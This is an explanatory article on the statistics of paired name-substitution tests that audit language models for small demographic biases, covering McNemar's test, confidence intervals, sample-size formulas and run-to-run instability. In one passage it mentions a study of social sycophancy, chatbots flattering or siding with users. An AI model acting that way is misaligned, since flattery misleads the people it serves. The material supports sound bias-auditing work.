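# Small demographic effects in language models: how many paired prompts detect them, and when they matter

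## What does a name-substitution test measure, and what is a small effect?

A name-substitution test checks whether a language model answers differently depending on the demographic group a person's name suggests. The tester writes a case, such as a job application or a loan file, sends it to the model twice with only the name changed, and compares the answers. Researchers use these tests to look for bias in tasks like screening résumés, recommending credit and deciding which patients to see first. They often find small differences of a few percentage points in how often the model answers yes, or a few hundredths of a point on a rating scale. Differences of that size are hard to tell from chance, and even a real one may not matter.

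A demographic cue is the part of a prompt that signals group membership. In a name-substitution test the cue is a name, but it can also be a pronoun or a stated race. Paired prompts are two prompts identical except for the cue. The paired difference is the model's answer to one prompt minus its answer to the other.

*What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2025) traces the method to the civil rights movement, when pairs of testers who looked and behaved alike, apart from an attribute such as race, applied for jobs or housing. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan used written applications instead, answering job advertisements with fictitious résumés under Black-sounding and White-sounding names. An employer would notice the same résumé arriving twice under different names. But a language model that handles each prompt in a fresh session carries nothing over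 from the first to the second, so the tester can make the two prompts identical except for the name.

A name-substitution test measures the effect of names. Salinas and colleagues note that their own audit identifies the effect of a feature that correlates with race, which is not quite the effect of race. They chose 40 names that Americans in surveys most consistently associated with one race and gender, but a name can also suggest social class as well as race, and Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, concede that their design cannot separate the two. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, used other cues as well, signalling gender by swapping pronouns, by turning "Neil" into "Neila", or by adding an explicit marker such as "male Director". *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment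 by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group produced only partly overlapping changes, and the apparent bias varied in size and even direction with the cue. A name-substitution result therefore shows only an effect of names unless it has been repeated with another cue.

### A yes-or-no test and a rating test

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a yes-or-no test on fourteen models. For each of about 6,000 real entry-level job postings in the United States, they built four pairs of candidates, 24,024 pairs in all. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in their first and last names, which were distinctively Black for one and distinctively White for the other. The researchers prompted the model to act as a hiring manager and say in one word whether the candidate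 should get a phone screen.

Each such pair has four possible outcomes: yes to both candidates, no to both, yes only to the first, or yes only to the second. A pair is discordant if only one candidate gets a yes, and the share of pairs that are discordant is the discordance rate, or flip rate.

Vohra and Ravikiran asked five models to rate applications from 1 to 5, so a paired difference can be any whole number from −4 to 4. They took 12 nameless profiles in each of three domains (hiring, lending and emergency triage) and combined each profile with the same 40 names, which gives 480 applications per domain.

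The effects a test can detect depend on the outcome it measures. If a name makes a yes slightly less probable, a yes-or-no answer changes only for borderline candidates. Salinas and colleagues asked for dollar amounts and probabilities for this reason. They suspect that an earlier audit by Veldanda and colleagues found no racial or gender bias because binary answers were too coarse to reveal it. But many of the decisions people worry about are binary.

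### 2,000 pairs, worked through

The numbers in this example are constructed and come from no audit. A model decides 2,000 cases, each once under name A and once under name B:

| | Yes under B | No under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Yes under A** | 1,000 | 180 | 1,180 |
| **No under A** | 120 | 700 | 820 |
| **Total** | 1,120 | 880 | 2,000 |

The acceptance rate is 59% (1,180 of 2,000) under name A and 56% (1,120 of 2,000) under name B, a difference of 3 percentage points. The discordance rate is 15% (300 of 2,000).

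Only the discordant pairs contribute to the difference in acceptance rates. The 1,000 pairs with two yeses add equally to both rates and the 700 with two noes add to neither, so the gap is (180 − 120) / 2,000, or 3 percentage points. The 15% of pairs that flip doesn't measure the size of the bias, because most of the flips cancel and some might have happened without any change of name, since a model can answer the same prompt differently on a second run.

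McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, therefore ignores the 1,700 pairs that agree and compares 180 with 120. Suppose that the names make no difference on balance (statisticians call this the null hypothesis). Then each discordant pair is a fair coin toss between "yes only under A" and "yes only under B". Three hundred tosses give 150 of each on average, with a standard deviation of about 8.7. The observed 180 lies 30 above the average, or about 3.5 standard deviations. The usual formula arrives at the same figure directly. With *b* and *c* for the two discordant counts,

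$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}} = \frac{180 - 120}{\sqrt{300}} \approx 3.5$$

The test has several variants, and Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, show that the choice between them can matter when there are few discordant pairs. In one of their examples, 21 children give eight discordant pairs, split seven to one, and the p-value (defined just below) ranges from 0.034 to 0.077 depending on the variant. With 300 discordant pairs, the choice hardly matters. Gao and colleagues used a version with a "continuity correction", which Fagerland and colleagues advise against because it is too conservative. But for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model Gao and colleagues tested, the discordant pairs split 953 to 443 in favour of White names, and any version gives a *z* above 13.

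A *z* of 3.5 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0005. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were correct. In this case, 300 tosses of a fair coin would produce a gap of 60 or more between heads and tails, in either direction, about 5 times in 10,000 attempts. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

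The calculation behind the p-value of 0.0005 assumes that the model treats the two names alike, so the p-value cannot be the probability that it does. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists this misreading first among 25 misinterpretations. The paper also stresses the calculation's other assumptions. One of them here is that the 2,000 pairs are independent of one another, which is not true if an audit reuses a dozen profiles under many names.

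### The right interval and the wrong one

The estimate, 3 points, and the confidence interval around it describe the size of the effect, which a p-value does not measure. A 95% confidence interval is a range from a procedure that, if its assumptions hold, captures the true value 95% of the time over many repetitions.

To compute it, start with the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the truth that chance alone would cause. For paired yes-or-no data with *N* pairs it is

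$$SE = \frac{\sqrt{(b + c) - (b - c)^2/N}}{N} = \frac{\sqrt{300 - 1.8}}{2000} \approx 0.0086$$

or 0.86 percentage points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, from about 1.3 to 4.7 points.

Now suppose an analyst overlooks the pairing and treats the two columns of answers as if they came from 2,000 cases under name A and 2,000 unrelated cases under name B. The textbook formula for two independent groups gives

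$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.59 \times 0.41}{2000} + \frac{0.56 \times 0.44}{2000}} \approx 0.0156$$

and an interval from about −0.1 to 6.1 points. That is 1.8 times as wide, and it includes zero. From exactly the same answers, one analyst reports a clear difference and the other reports that there might be none.

The second analyst is wrong because most of the variation in the data has nothing to do with names. Some applicants are stronger than others, and a strong applicant tends to get a yes under both names. Subtracting within each pair removes that variation. The independent-groups formula leaves it in, to allow for the chance that the applicants under name A were better qualified than those under name B. The design rules out that difference because the same applicants appear under both names.

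Readers can't correct this error if an audit reports only the two acceptance rates. Hirji and Fagerland (2011), in *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data*, explain that the paired interval depends on the counts of agreeing and disagreeing pairs. Rates of 59% and 56% could come from only 60 disagreeing pairs, all favouring name A, which gives *z* = 7.7 and an interval from 2.3 to 3.7 points. They could also come from 880 disagreeing pairs favouring name A and 820 favouring the other name, which gives *z* = 1.5 and an interval from −1.0 to 7.0 points.

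Hirji and Fagerland found that three of 12 matched case-control studies in medicine had used unpaired methods. The same mistake seems to occur in audits of language models. Arcuschin and colleagues used McNemar's test with strict thresholds (p-values of roughly 0.0016 or below) to flag 52 shifts in hiring, loan and admissions decisions. Yet a third of their 95% intervals for those shifts include zero, which should not happen after so strict a test on the same pairs. The likely reason is that they computed the intervals with the Agresti–Caffo method, which is meant for independent samples. If so, their evidence is stronger than the intervals suggest.

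### Power and the minimum detectable effect

Statistical power is the probability that a study design will detect an effect of a given size, if that effect exists. Unlike the p-value and the interval, it can be calculated before any data are collected. With the design above (2,000 independent pairs, a discordance rate of 15% and a threshold of 0.05), about 93% of studies would detect a true difference of 3 points. Only about 21% would detect a true difference of 1 point, and the rest would report no significant difference even though one existed.

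The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. For this design it is about 2.4 points. A smaller true effect can still produce a statistically significant result, but is less likely to.

Neither number helps interpret a finished result. Greenland and colleagues point out that power calculated from the observed effect is only the p-value in another form. The 93% here describes how often future studies would detect a difference if the true difference were 3 points. Observing a 3-point difference doesn't establish that the true difference is 3 points, since the interval also includes 1.5 and 4.5.

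### What a shift of 0.05 means on a scale of whole numbers

An average shift of 0.05 on a 1-to-5 scale means that the paired differences in 100 cases add up to 5 points. Each answer can change only by whole points, so in the simplest case, five applicants score one point higher under name A and the other 95 score the same under both names.

The same net shift can come from very different numbers of changed scores. If 30 applicants went up a point and 25 went down a point, the average shift would again be 0.05, although more than half of the scores had changed. The share of scores that change is the counterpart of the discordance rate and affects detection in the same way. The standard error for ratings is the standard deviation of the paired differences divided by the square root of the number of pairs. With 100 pairs, the average is 2.3 standard errors from zero in the first pattern and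 only 0.7 in the second. A report of an average shift therefore needs to include the standard deviation of the paired differences. The standard deviation of the ratings themselves is no substitute, because it mostly reflects how much the applicants differ from each other.

Recent audits typically report effects of about this size. Gao and colleagues measured race gaps ranging from 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names to 3.0 in favour of Black names, and Vohra and Ravikiran found ratings 0.047 points higher for Black names than for White names.

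### Detectable is not the same as important

Practical significance is whether an effect is large enough to matter for the decision at hand. In the constructed example, one name gets 60 more acceptances per 2,000 cases than the other. Whether that is a lot depends on what an acceptance leads to, how many people the system judges and what they stand to lose, none of which the p-value of 0.0005 measures.

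Statistical significance depends on the number of pairs as well as the size of the difference. With 200 pairs in the same proportions as the original example, the discordant pairs split 18 to 12. The difference is still 3 points, but the p-value is now 0.27, which is not significant. With 200,000 pairs, of which 15,300 are discordant in one direction and 14,700 in the other, the *z* and p-value are the same as in the original example, but the difference is only 0.3 points. Because prompts cost little to run, audits of language models can use samples large enough for very small differences to be significant.

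Even trained people confuse statistical significance with importance. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how people read statistical results. In one study, 35.2% of 418 academic psychologists in Spain agreed that a statistically significant result implies an important effect.

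## How many paired prompts does it take to detect a difference of a few percentage points?

An audit of yes-or-no decisions needs roughly 900 to 1,700 paired prompts to detect a difference of 3 percentage points, and roughly 8,000 to 16,000 to detect a difference of 1 point. These figures assume the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. They also assume independent pairs, so an audit that reuses a few cases or names many times needs more. Within each range, the number rises with the discordance rate, the share of pairs in which the two decisions differ, because differences that arise for other reasons make the effect of the names harder to detect.

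### Deriving the formula

Let ψ (psi) be the discordance rate and Δ (delta) the true difference in acceptance rates. Each pair scores +1 if only name A gets a yes, −1 if only name B does, and 0 if the two answers agree. The average score estimates Δ.

The standard error of that average depends on the variance of the scores. A squared score is 1 for a discordant pair and 0 for any other, so the squared scores average ψ, and the variance is ψ − Δ². With *n* pairs,

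$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\psi - \Delta^2}{n}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\psi}{n}}$$

This is the paired formula from the 2,000-pair example, written with shares instead of counts. The approximation is safe for small differences because Δ² is much smaller than ψ. For example, if ψ is 0.1 (10%) and Δ is 0.03 (3 points), Δ² is only 0.0009.

A result is significant at the 5% level if the estimate lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Suppose the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors. Chance would push the estimate below the threshold about as often as above it, so the study would have only 50% power. For 80% power the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors further out, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. So Δ must equal 2.80 standard errors, and solving for *n* gives

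$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, \frac{\psi}{\Delta^2} \approx 7.85 \, \frac{\psi}{\Delta^2}$$

Going from 1.96 to 2.80 doubles the required sample, but a study sized so that the expected result is just barely significant will miss the expected difference half the time, even if it is real. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example from leaderboards, which compare two models on the same questions. Statistically, this is the same problem as comparing one model's answers under two names. On a benchmark of 10,042 questions, gemma-7B beat Llama-3-8B by 0.46 points, with a p-value of 0.049. A test with 80% power to detect a true difference of that size would need 20,255 questions.

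### The fuller formula

The short formula leaves out a small correction. R. J. Connor published a more careful version in 1987, which the statistics company Zarathu gives as computer code:

$$n = \frac{\left(z_{1-\alpha/2}\sqrt{\psi} + z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{\psi - \Delta^2}\right)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here α is the significance level and 1 − β is the power, so the two *z* values are again 1.96 and 0.84. The term with √ψ is the threshold for significance. McNemar's test calculates this threshold assuming that the names make no difference, so Δ is zero and the variance of the scores is ψ. The term with √(ψ − Δ²) allows for chance variation in the estimate when the true difference is Δ. Dividing by Δ² converts the result into a number of pairs.

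The correction matters only for large effects. In Zarathu's example, 45% of pairs are discordant in one direction and 5% in the other, a difference of 40 points. Connor's formula gives 23 pairs and the short formula gives 25. Kotawala's version uses ψ − Δ² in both places, which would give 17. For differences of 5 points or less, at the discordance rates in the table below, the three formulas agree to within a few pairs.

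The main alternative to Connor's formula is one that Olli Miettinen published in 1968. Lachin (1992), in *Power and sample size evaluation for the McNemar test*, compared the formulas and found that they differ mainly in the variance they assume when a real difference exists. According to the documentation of the statistics package SAS, which cites Lachin, Miettinen's formula is slightly more accurate but tends to give slightly too few pairs, while Connor's tends to give slightly too many.

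### Sample sizes for 1 to 5 points

The table gives the number of pairs needed for 80% power at the 5% significance level, rounded to the nearest ten. The short formula and Connor's formula give the same rounded numbers. Each pair consists of two prompts.

| True difference (Δ) | Discordance rate 10% | Discordance rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,850 | 15,700 |
| 2 points | 1,960 | 3,920 |
| 3 points | 870 | 1,740 |
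| 5 points | 310 | 630 |

Detecting a difference half as large with the same power takes four times as many pairs, as the rows for 1 and 2 points show. This is because the standard error must also be half as large, and it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs.

For a given difference, doubling the discordance rate doubles the number of pairs needed, even though only discordant pairs carry information about the difference. Each discordant pair is like one of the coin tosses in the previous section. With a difference of 3 points and a discordance rate of 10%, 6.5% of pairs favour name A and 3.5% favour name B, so the coin lands on A 65% of the time. At a discordance rate of 20%, the split is 11.5% to 8.5%, and the coin lands on A only 57.5% of the time. Detecting the bias takes about 87 tosses in the first case and about 350 in the second. The number of pairs doubles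 because discordant pairs are twice as common at the higher rate, but about four times as many are needed.

The rule of four holds only if the discordance rate stays the same as the effect shrinks. If names moved decisions in only one direction, and nothing else moved them, ψ would equal Δ, the formula would become 7.85/Δ, and halving the effect would only double the sample. This is the best case for any audit, because the discordance rate can't be smaller than the difference. Even then, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 260 pairs.

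Real audits are usually far from the best case. Arcuschin and colleagues observed discordance rates of 5% to 20%, while the shifts they flagged averaged 3.4 points. Some of that discordance may be run-to-run noise. The formula above reproduces their calculations of the smallest effects their design could detect. At a discordance rate of 20% and the 5% significance level, 800 pairs can detect a difference of 4.4 points, and 1,600 pairs can detect 3.1. Audits that run many tests need stricter thresholds, which increase the smallest difference they can detect.

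The formula also works on published results. The counts that Gao and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5 Turbo give a discordance rate of 5.8% and a difference of 2.1 points. An audit would need about 1,000 independent pairs to detect a difference of that size. Their 24,024 pairs, if independent, could detect a difference of about 0.4 points.

Kotawala checked the formula on real data, using three pairs of models whose scores differed by 6.3 to 10.1 points. For each pair, Kotawala drew 1,000 random samples of questions, each the size calculated from the formula, and ran McNemar's test on each sample. The test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of samples. With a fifth fewer questions per sample, the rate fell to between 69% and 72%.

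### How much pairing saves

An auditor could instead send one set of cases under name A and a different, unrelated set under name B. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for independent groups. For two groups of equal size it comes to

$$n_{\text{per group}} = 7.85 \, \frac{p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)}{\Delta^2}$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two acceptance rates. If both are close to 50%, the numerator is about 0.5, and a difference of 3 points takes about 4,360 cases per group, or 8,720 prompts. The paired design takes 870 pairs (1,740 prompts) at a discordance rate of 10% and 1,740 pairs (3,480 prompts) at 20%. So pairing cuts the number of prompts by a factor of 5 in the first case and 2.5 in the second.

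In general, the saving is about 2*p*(1 − *p*)/ψ, where *p* is the acceptance rate. The numerator is how often two unrelated answers would differ, which is half the time at an acceptance rate of 50%. Pairing helps to the extent that the two answers to one case agree more often than unrelated answers would. Statisticians often describe this agreement with a correlation ρ (rho), which is 0 for unrelated answers and 1 for answers that always match. The saving is then 1/(1 − ρ).

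Across 40 comparisons between language models, Kotawala found that the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one (range 1.33 to 5.39). Pairing may well save more in name-substitution tests, because changing the name in a prompt probably changes the answer less often than switching to another model does.

But pairing gains little when ψ is close to 2*p*(1 − *p*). This can happen if the model's answers are so unstable that they hardly depend on the case, or if the model accepts almost nobody. At an acceptance rate of 5%, two unrelated answers would differ only 9.5% of the time, so with a discordance rate of 8%, pairing reduces the required sample size by a factor of only 1.2. Pairing also gains little if all the cases are equally borderline, because there are then no differences between cases for it to remove.

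Even then, pairing has no downside for a model auditor, because the number of prompts is the same either way. Pairing is riskier in audits of employers, who may notice two similar applications. *Technical Aspects of Correspondence Studies* (Lahey and Beasley, 2016) discusses both the advantages and the drawbacks of matched pairs.

Researchers sometimes plan a paired study with the unpaired formula. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested whether chatbots flatter or side with users more on consumer websites than through the programming interfaces that developers use. Their prompts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a personal conflict. They calculated with G*Power that distinguishing a rate of 50% from one of 57% would take 796 observations per condition, assuming independent observations.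 They then sent the same 1,000 prompts through both routes.

Klem and Peters call the calculation an approximate benchmark, and it overestimated the number of pairs needed. For a paired comparison with a 7-point difference, the short formula gives 320 pairs at a discordance rate of 20% and 480 at 30%. It gives 800 only if half of all pairs are discordant, at which point pairing no longer helps.

### A shortcut that halves the sample

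Other planning mistakes leave a study too small. Kotawala describes one that can happen when a researcher has only a sample-size calculator for unpaired data and tries to adjust its result for pairing.

Many such calculators measure the difference between two rates with Cohen's *h*, which is

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_A} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_B}$$

The transformation makes differences comparable across base rates, since a gap between 5% and 10% is easier to detect than one between 50% and 55%. Comparing one measured rate with a fixed, known value takes 7.85/*h*² observations. Comparing two independent groups takes twice that in each group, because both rates now come with sampling error. The researcher can then multiply by (1 − ρ) to allow for pairing, so the right number of pairs is about

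$$n \approx (1-\rho)\,\frac{2 \times 7.85}{h^2}$$

The shortcut leaves out the factor of 2. In Kotawala's example, with rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30, the shortcut gives 515 pairs, but the correct number is 1,028. Kotawala proves that the ratio of the shortcut's result to the correct number approaches one half as the difference shrinks. On the 40 real comparisons, it ranged from 0.487 to 0.562. A study with half the pairs it needs has about 51% power instead of 80%.

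Kotawala also claims that two widely used programs, G*Power and the *pwr* package for R, return sample sizes without the factor of 2. This looks wrong. Klem and Peters got 796 per condition from G*Power, and would have got 398 without the factor of 2. The *pwr* package also includes it, giving 1,565 per group for 55% against 50%. Multiplying either program's output by (1 − ρ) would therefore give roughly the right number of pairs.

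The algebra is still correct. A researcher could make the mistake in *pwr* by choosing its test for a single proportion, which returns 7.85/*h*². Kotawala doesn't claim to know how often the error occurs in published evaluations. A planner who works from the discordance rate avoids the problem, because the formula with ψ is designed for pairs.

### Ratings

The same reasoning works for ratings, with the standard deviation of the paired differences in place of √ψ. The minimum detectable effect is

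$$MDE = 2.80 \times \frac{SD_D}{\sqrt{n}}$$

and the number of pairs needed to detect an average shift of Δ is 7.85 × *SD*²/Δ², with the same standard deviation.

Suppose a model rates applicants from 1 to 5, and changing the name moves a quarter of the ratings by one point, some up and some down. The squared differences then average 0.25, so the standard deviation is about 0.5. With 1,000 pairs, the minimum detectable effect is 2.80 × 0.5/√1000, or about 0.044 rating points. Detecting an average shift of 0.05 points takes about 785 pairs, and a shift of 0.02 takes about 4,900.

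Planners often know only how much the ratings themselves vary. If the ratings have the same standard deviation *SD* under both names, and the two ratings of a case have correlation *r*, then

$$SD_D = SD \times \sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

With a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.875, this gives 0.5 again. Putting the 1 into the formula directly would give 3,140 pairs to detect a shift of 0.05, which is four times the correct number. Forgetting the 2 under the square root would give half the correct number, and is another form of the shortcut error.

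Ratings on a short scale don't follow a normal distribution, but with hundreds of pairs this matters little. For graded scores, Kotawala recommends the paired bootstrap, which redraws the pairs at random many times and measures how much the average shift varies. In simulations with skewed scores, the bootstrap reached 80% power at a sample size within 6% of the one given by the formula.

### Estimating the discordance rate in advance

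To use the formula, researchers must estimate ψ, the discordance rate, before they run the audit. The *Sample Size Calculator* from India's National Institute of Veterinary Epidemiology and Disease Informatics (NIVEDI) calls this the parameter that researchers most often guess badly, and advises them to report how they obtained it.

Researchers who audit employers have long faced this difficulty. In 2016 the sociologists Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson published power calculations for McNemar's test, using data from an audit of how misdemeanor arrest records affect job applications. They warned that power falls as the discordance rate rises, and that the rate is hard to know in advance. They also covered Cochran's Q test, for studies with more than two versions of each application, and the Stuart–Maxwell test, for outcomes with more than two categories. A model audit needs Cochran's Q if it compares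 four demographic groups at once, and Stuart–Maxwell if the model can answer "refer to a colleague" as well as yes and no.

A model auditor can estimate ψ by running a pilot. Suppose 30 of 200 pilot pairs are discordant. The estimate is then 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 10% to 20%. Across that interval, detecting a 3-point difference takes between 870 and 1,740 pairs. Since prompts cost little, it is sensible to plan for the upper end.

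Whether it is safe to guess ψ too low depends on what the planner has fixed. If the planner has fixed the ratio between the two kinds of discordant pair, for example at 65 to 35, a low guess inflates the sample, which is why NIVEDI advises that it is safe. Detecting that imbalance takes about 87 discordant pairs, which means 870 pairs in all if ψ is 10% and 1,740 if ψ is 5%. But an auditor who wants to detect a difference of 3 percentage points has fixed Δ instead, and then a lower ψ gives a smaller sample. Guessing 5% when the truth is 10% would lead to about 435 pairs, half the number needed.

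A pilot is much less useful for estimating the difference. With 200 pairs and a discordance rate of 15%, the standard error of the estimated difference is 2.7 points. If the true difference is 3 points, the pilot could easily show 5.7, which is one standard error too high. An auditor who planned around 5.7 would run about 360 pairs and have a 31% chance of detecting the real effect. The pilot could just as easily show 0.3 points, and the auditor would then plan for about 131,000 pairs. The auditor should therefore set Δ in the formula to the smallest difference they would want to know about, whatever the pilot shows.

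Some audits test whether a difference exceeds a set tolerance rather than zero. For these audits, Singh and colleagues subtract the tolerance from the expected difference before squaring it in their formula. Showing that a 3-point gap is larger than 1 point therefore takes as many pairs as detecting a 2-point gap. At a discordance rate of 10%, that is 1,960 pairs, compared with 870 to show that the 3-point gap is larger than zero. Singh and colleagues also warn that using a pilot to set the size of the main study may bias the final estimate, and they recommend pooling the pilot's estimates with those of the main study.

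The plan should also allow for unusable answers. If a model refuses one of the two prompts or replies with something other than yes or no, the auditor loses the whole pair. If 5% of answers are unusable and failures are unrelated within pairs, almost 10% of pairs drop out, so an audit that needs 870 complete pairs should start with about 965. Re-running failed prompts reduces the loss. Klem and Peters did this where they could, and in the part of their study that scored answers in pairs, they lost only 16 of 19,000.

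### When there are few discordant pairs

All the formulas above use the normal distribution to approximate coin-toss probabilities, which is accurate only when there are many discordant pairs. When there are few, an exact test calculates those probabilities directly.

The exact test needs at least six discordant pairs to reach significance at the 5% level, however strongly the names affect the model. If five discordant pairs all favour the same name, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625. If six do, it is 0.031.

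*Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) applies this to 60-task benchmarks used to test whether add-on procedures make AI agents more reliable. Six tasks out of 60 is 10%, so an observed improvement smaller than 10 points can't pass the test. A procedure that truly fixed 5% of tasks and broke none would pass only about 7.9% of the time. Detecting it with 80% power would take 157 tasks, and the short formula gives the same number when ψ and Δ are both 5%.

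With more discordant pairs, the exact test is still slightly less powerful. Kotawala simulated 500-pair studies for which the formula predicted 80% power. Median power was 79% for McNemar's ordinary test and 76% for the exact test, which would need about 8% more pairs to make up the difference. In the worst case, the exact test's power was about 10 points below the target. The "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result, also had a median power of 79%.

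An auditor can check for this problem by multiplying the planned number of pairs by the expected discordance rate. The smallest design in the table, 310 pairs at 10%, would produce about 31 discordant pairs. If the product is much lower than that, the auditor can use software such as SAS to calculate the power of the exact test directly. The software calculates the power for every possible number of discordant pairs, then averages these values, weighted by how likely each number is.

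## How much of a difference is the model disagreeing with itself?

A language model may accept a candidate on one run and reject the same candidate, with the same name, on the next. The instability floor is the share of decisions that change when a tester runs the identical prompt again. Researchers measured a floor of 8.7% for one AI agent making clinical decisions. If an audit of that agent found that 9% of decisions flipped between two names, most or all of those flips could have happened without any change of name. The audit wouldn't rule out an effect of the names, though, because a small bias barely changes the flip rate.

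### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A language model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. If "yes" has a probability of 60% and "no" 40%, about four runs in ten give a "no". A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the more probable tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so repeated runs should give identical answers.

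Hosted models, which users reach over the internet, often give different answers to the same prompt, even when they are set to always pick the top-ranked token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces this to rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. Starting with 10²⁰, adding 0.1 and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a tester can't see or control. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the resulting tiny differences can change which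 token ranks first when the top two are almost tied.

Parallel computation alone can't explain why a model's calculations vary between runs of the same prompt, though people often attribute the variation to parallel parts of a graphics processor finishing in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a processor and got exactly the same result every time. Engineers can remove the dependence on batch size if they accept slower processing, but a tester can't do this from outside. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because a seed controls only the random draw and not the arithmetic before it (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

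*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that, at temperature 0, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini gave different text about a quarter of the time, and Meta's smaller llama3.1-8b less than a tenth of the time. Different wording can still lead to the same decision. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the same Llama model on their own hardware at temperature 0 for *AgentFairBench*, a benchmark of hiring, lending and medical triage decisions. The model repeated its yes-or-no decision 99.5% of the time and its numerical score 97.3% of the time. Anthropic's hosted Claude Haiku, which they reached through software with no temperature setting, repeated its score only 34.8% of the time.

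### Measuring the floor

The 8.7% comes from *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which tested an AI agent on 16 invented patient cases. For each patient, the agent rated the urgency, ordered tests, received the results, reconsidered, prescribed treatment and documented the case. The researchers scored six yes-or-no actions, such as admitting the patient or prescribing an opioid. They ran every case ten times on their primary model, Claude Haiku 4.5, without changing the patient's description.

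Ten runs form 45 pairs, so 16 cases and six actions give 4,320 comparisons. The two runs disagreed in 374 of them, or 8.7% (95% confidence interval 5.6% to 11.7%). The disagreement rate ranged from 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with controlled substances. The prompt gave no criteria for advising caution, which may explain part of the disagreement.

All ten runs agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and action, so the floor comes entirely from the other 21. It therefore depends heavily on how many borderline cases a test contains. An earlier attempt with only four cases gave a floor of 13.6%.

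Across six models, the floor ranged from 2.5% for Qwen3 4B to 23.7% for Phi-3 Mini, the two smallest models whose size is public. The models also differed in which actions were least stable, so a tester can't reuse a floor measured on another model or task. The agent's later steps also depended on its earlier answers, so instability could build up, which wouldn't happen in an audit that asks a single question.

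In a small pilot, Bellibatlu and colleagues changed the reference patient's description to a Black woman on Medicaid, and 6 of 24 actions flipped. Repeating the reference description word for word flipped 5 of 24. One of the reference prompts turned out to have been worded differently, so neither count is reliable, but without the repeat the 6 flips would have looked like bias. None of the earlier audits in their comparison reports a noise floor for each action alongside its flip rates, although the 2026 pain-management audit does report a noise floor.

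### What temperature 0 and voting remove

Bellibatlu and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and reran the four models they hosted themselves. The floor fell to zero for three of them and from 23.8% to 2.7% for the fourth, Phi-3 Mini. For gpt-oss-20b, which ran on a commercial server, the floor fell from 10.0% at temperature 1 to 2.4% at temperature 0. They couldn't set the temperature for Claude Haiku 4.5.

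An audit at temperature 0 is informative about a system that runs at temperature 0, but it can exaggerate or miss a bias in a system that samples its answers. Suppose the answer is a single token, "yes" or "no". At temperature 0, a name that raises the probability of "yes" from 49% to 52% changes the answer, while a name that raises it from 70% to 73% does not. With sampling, each name causes on average 3 extra acceptances per 100 runs.

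Asking several times and taking the majority answer also reduces instability. Voting over five runs reduced the primary model's floor from 8.7% to 5.3%, a fall of 39% (95% interval 18% to 64%). The fall was not larger because voting does little for borderline cases. If a model accepts a candidate 10% of the time, two single answers disagree in 18% of pairs, and two five-run votes disagree in 1.7%. If it accepts the candidate half the time, votes disagree as often as single answers.

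Voting also distorts the effect of a name. A rise from 50% to 53% in single answers becomes a rise from 50% to 55.6% in five-run majority votes, but a rise from 5% to 8% becomes one from 0.1% to 0.5%. A tester who has several runs should use the share of yes answers to estimate the effect on a system that answers once.

### Why flip rates hide small effects

Bellibatlu and colleagues derived exactly how the flip rate depends on the floor and on the effect of the name. Consider one case, and suppose that the model answers yes with probability $p_A$ under name A and $p_B$ under name B. The probability that the pair is discordant is

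$$d = p_A(1-p_B) + p_B(1-p_A) = p_A + p_B - 2p_Ap_B$$

Two runs under name A disagree with probability $f_A = 2p_A(1-p_A)$, which is the floor under that name. The floor under name B is $f_B = 2p_B(1-p_B)$. The average of the two floors is $p_A + p_B - p_A^2 - p_B^2$. Subtracting this from $d$ leaves $p_A^2 + p_B^2 - 2p_Ap_B$, which is $(p_A - p_B)^2$. So

$$d = \frac{f_A + f_B}{2} + (p_A - p_B)^2$$

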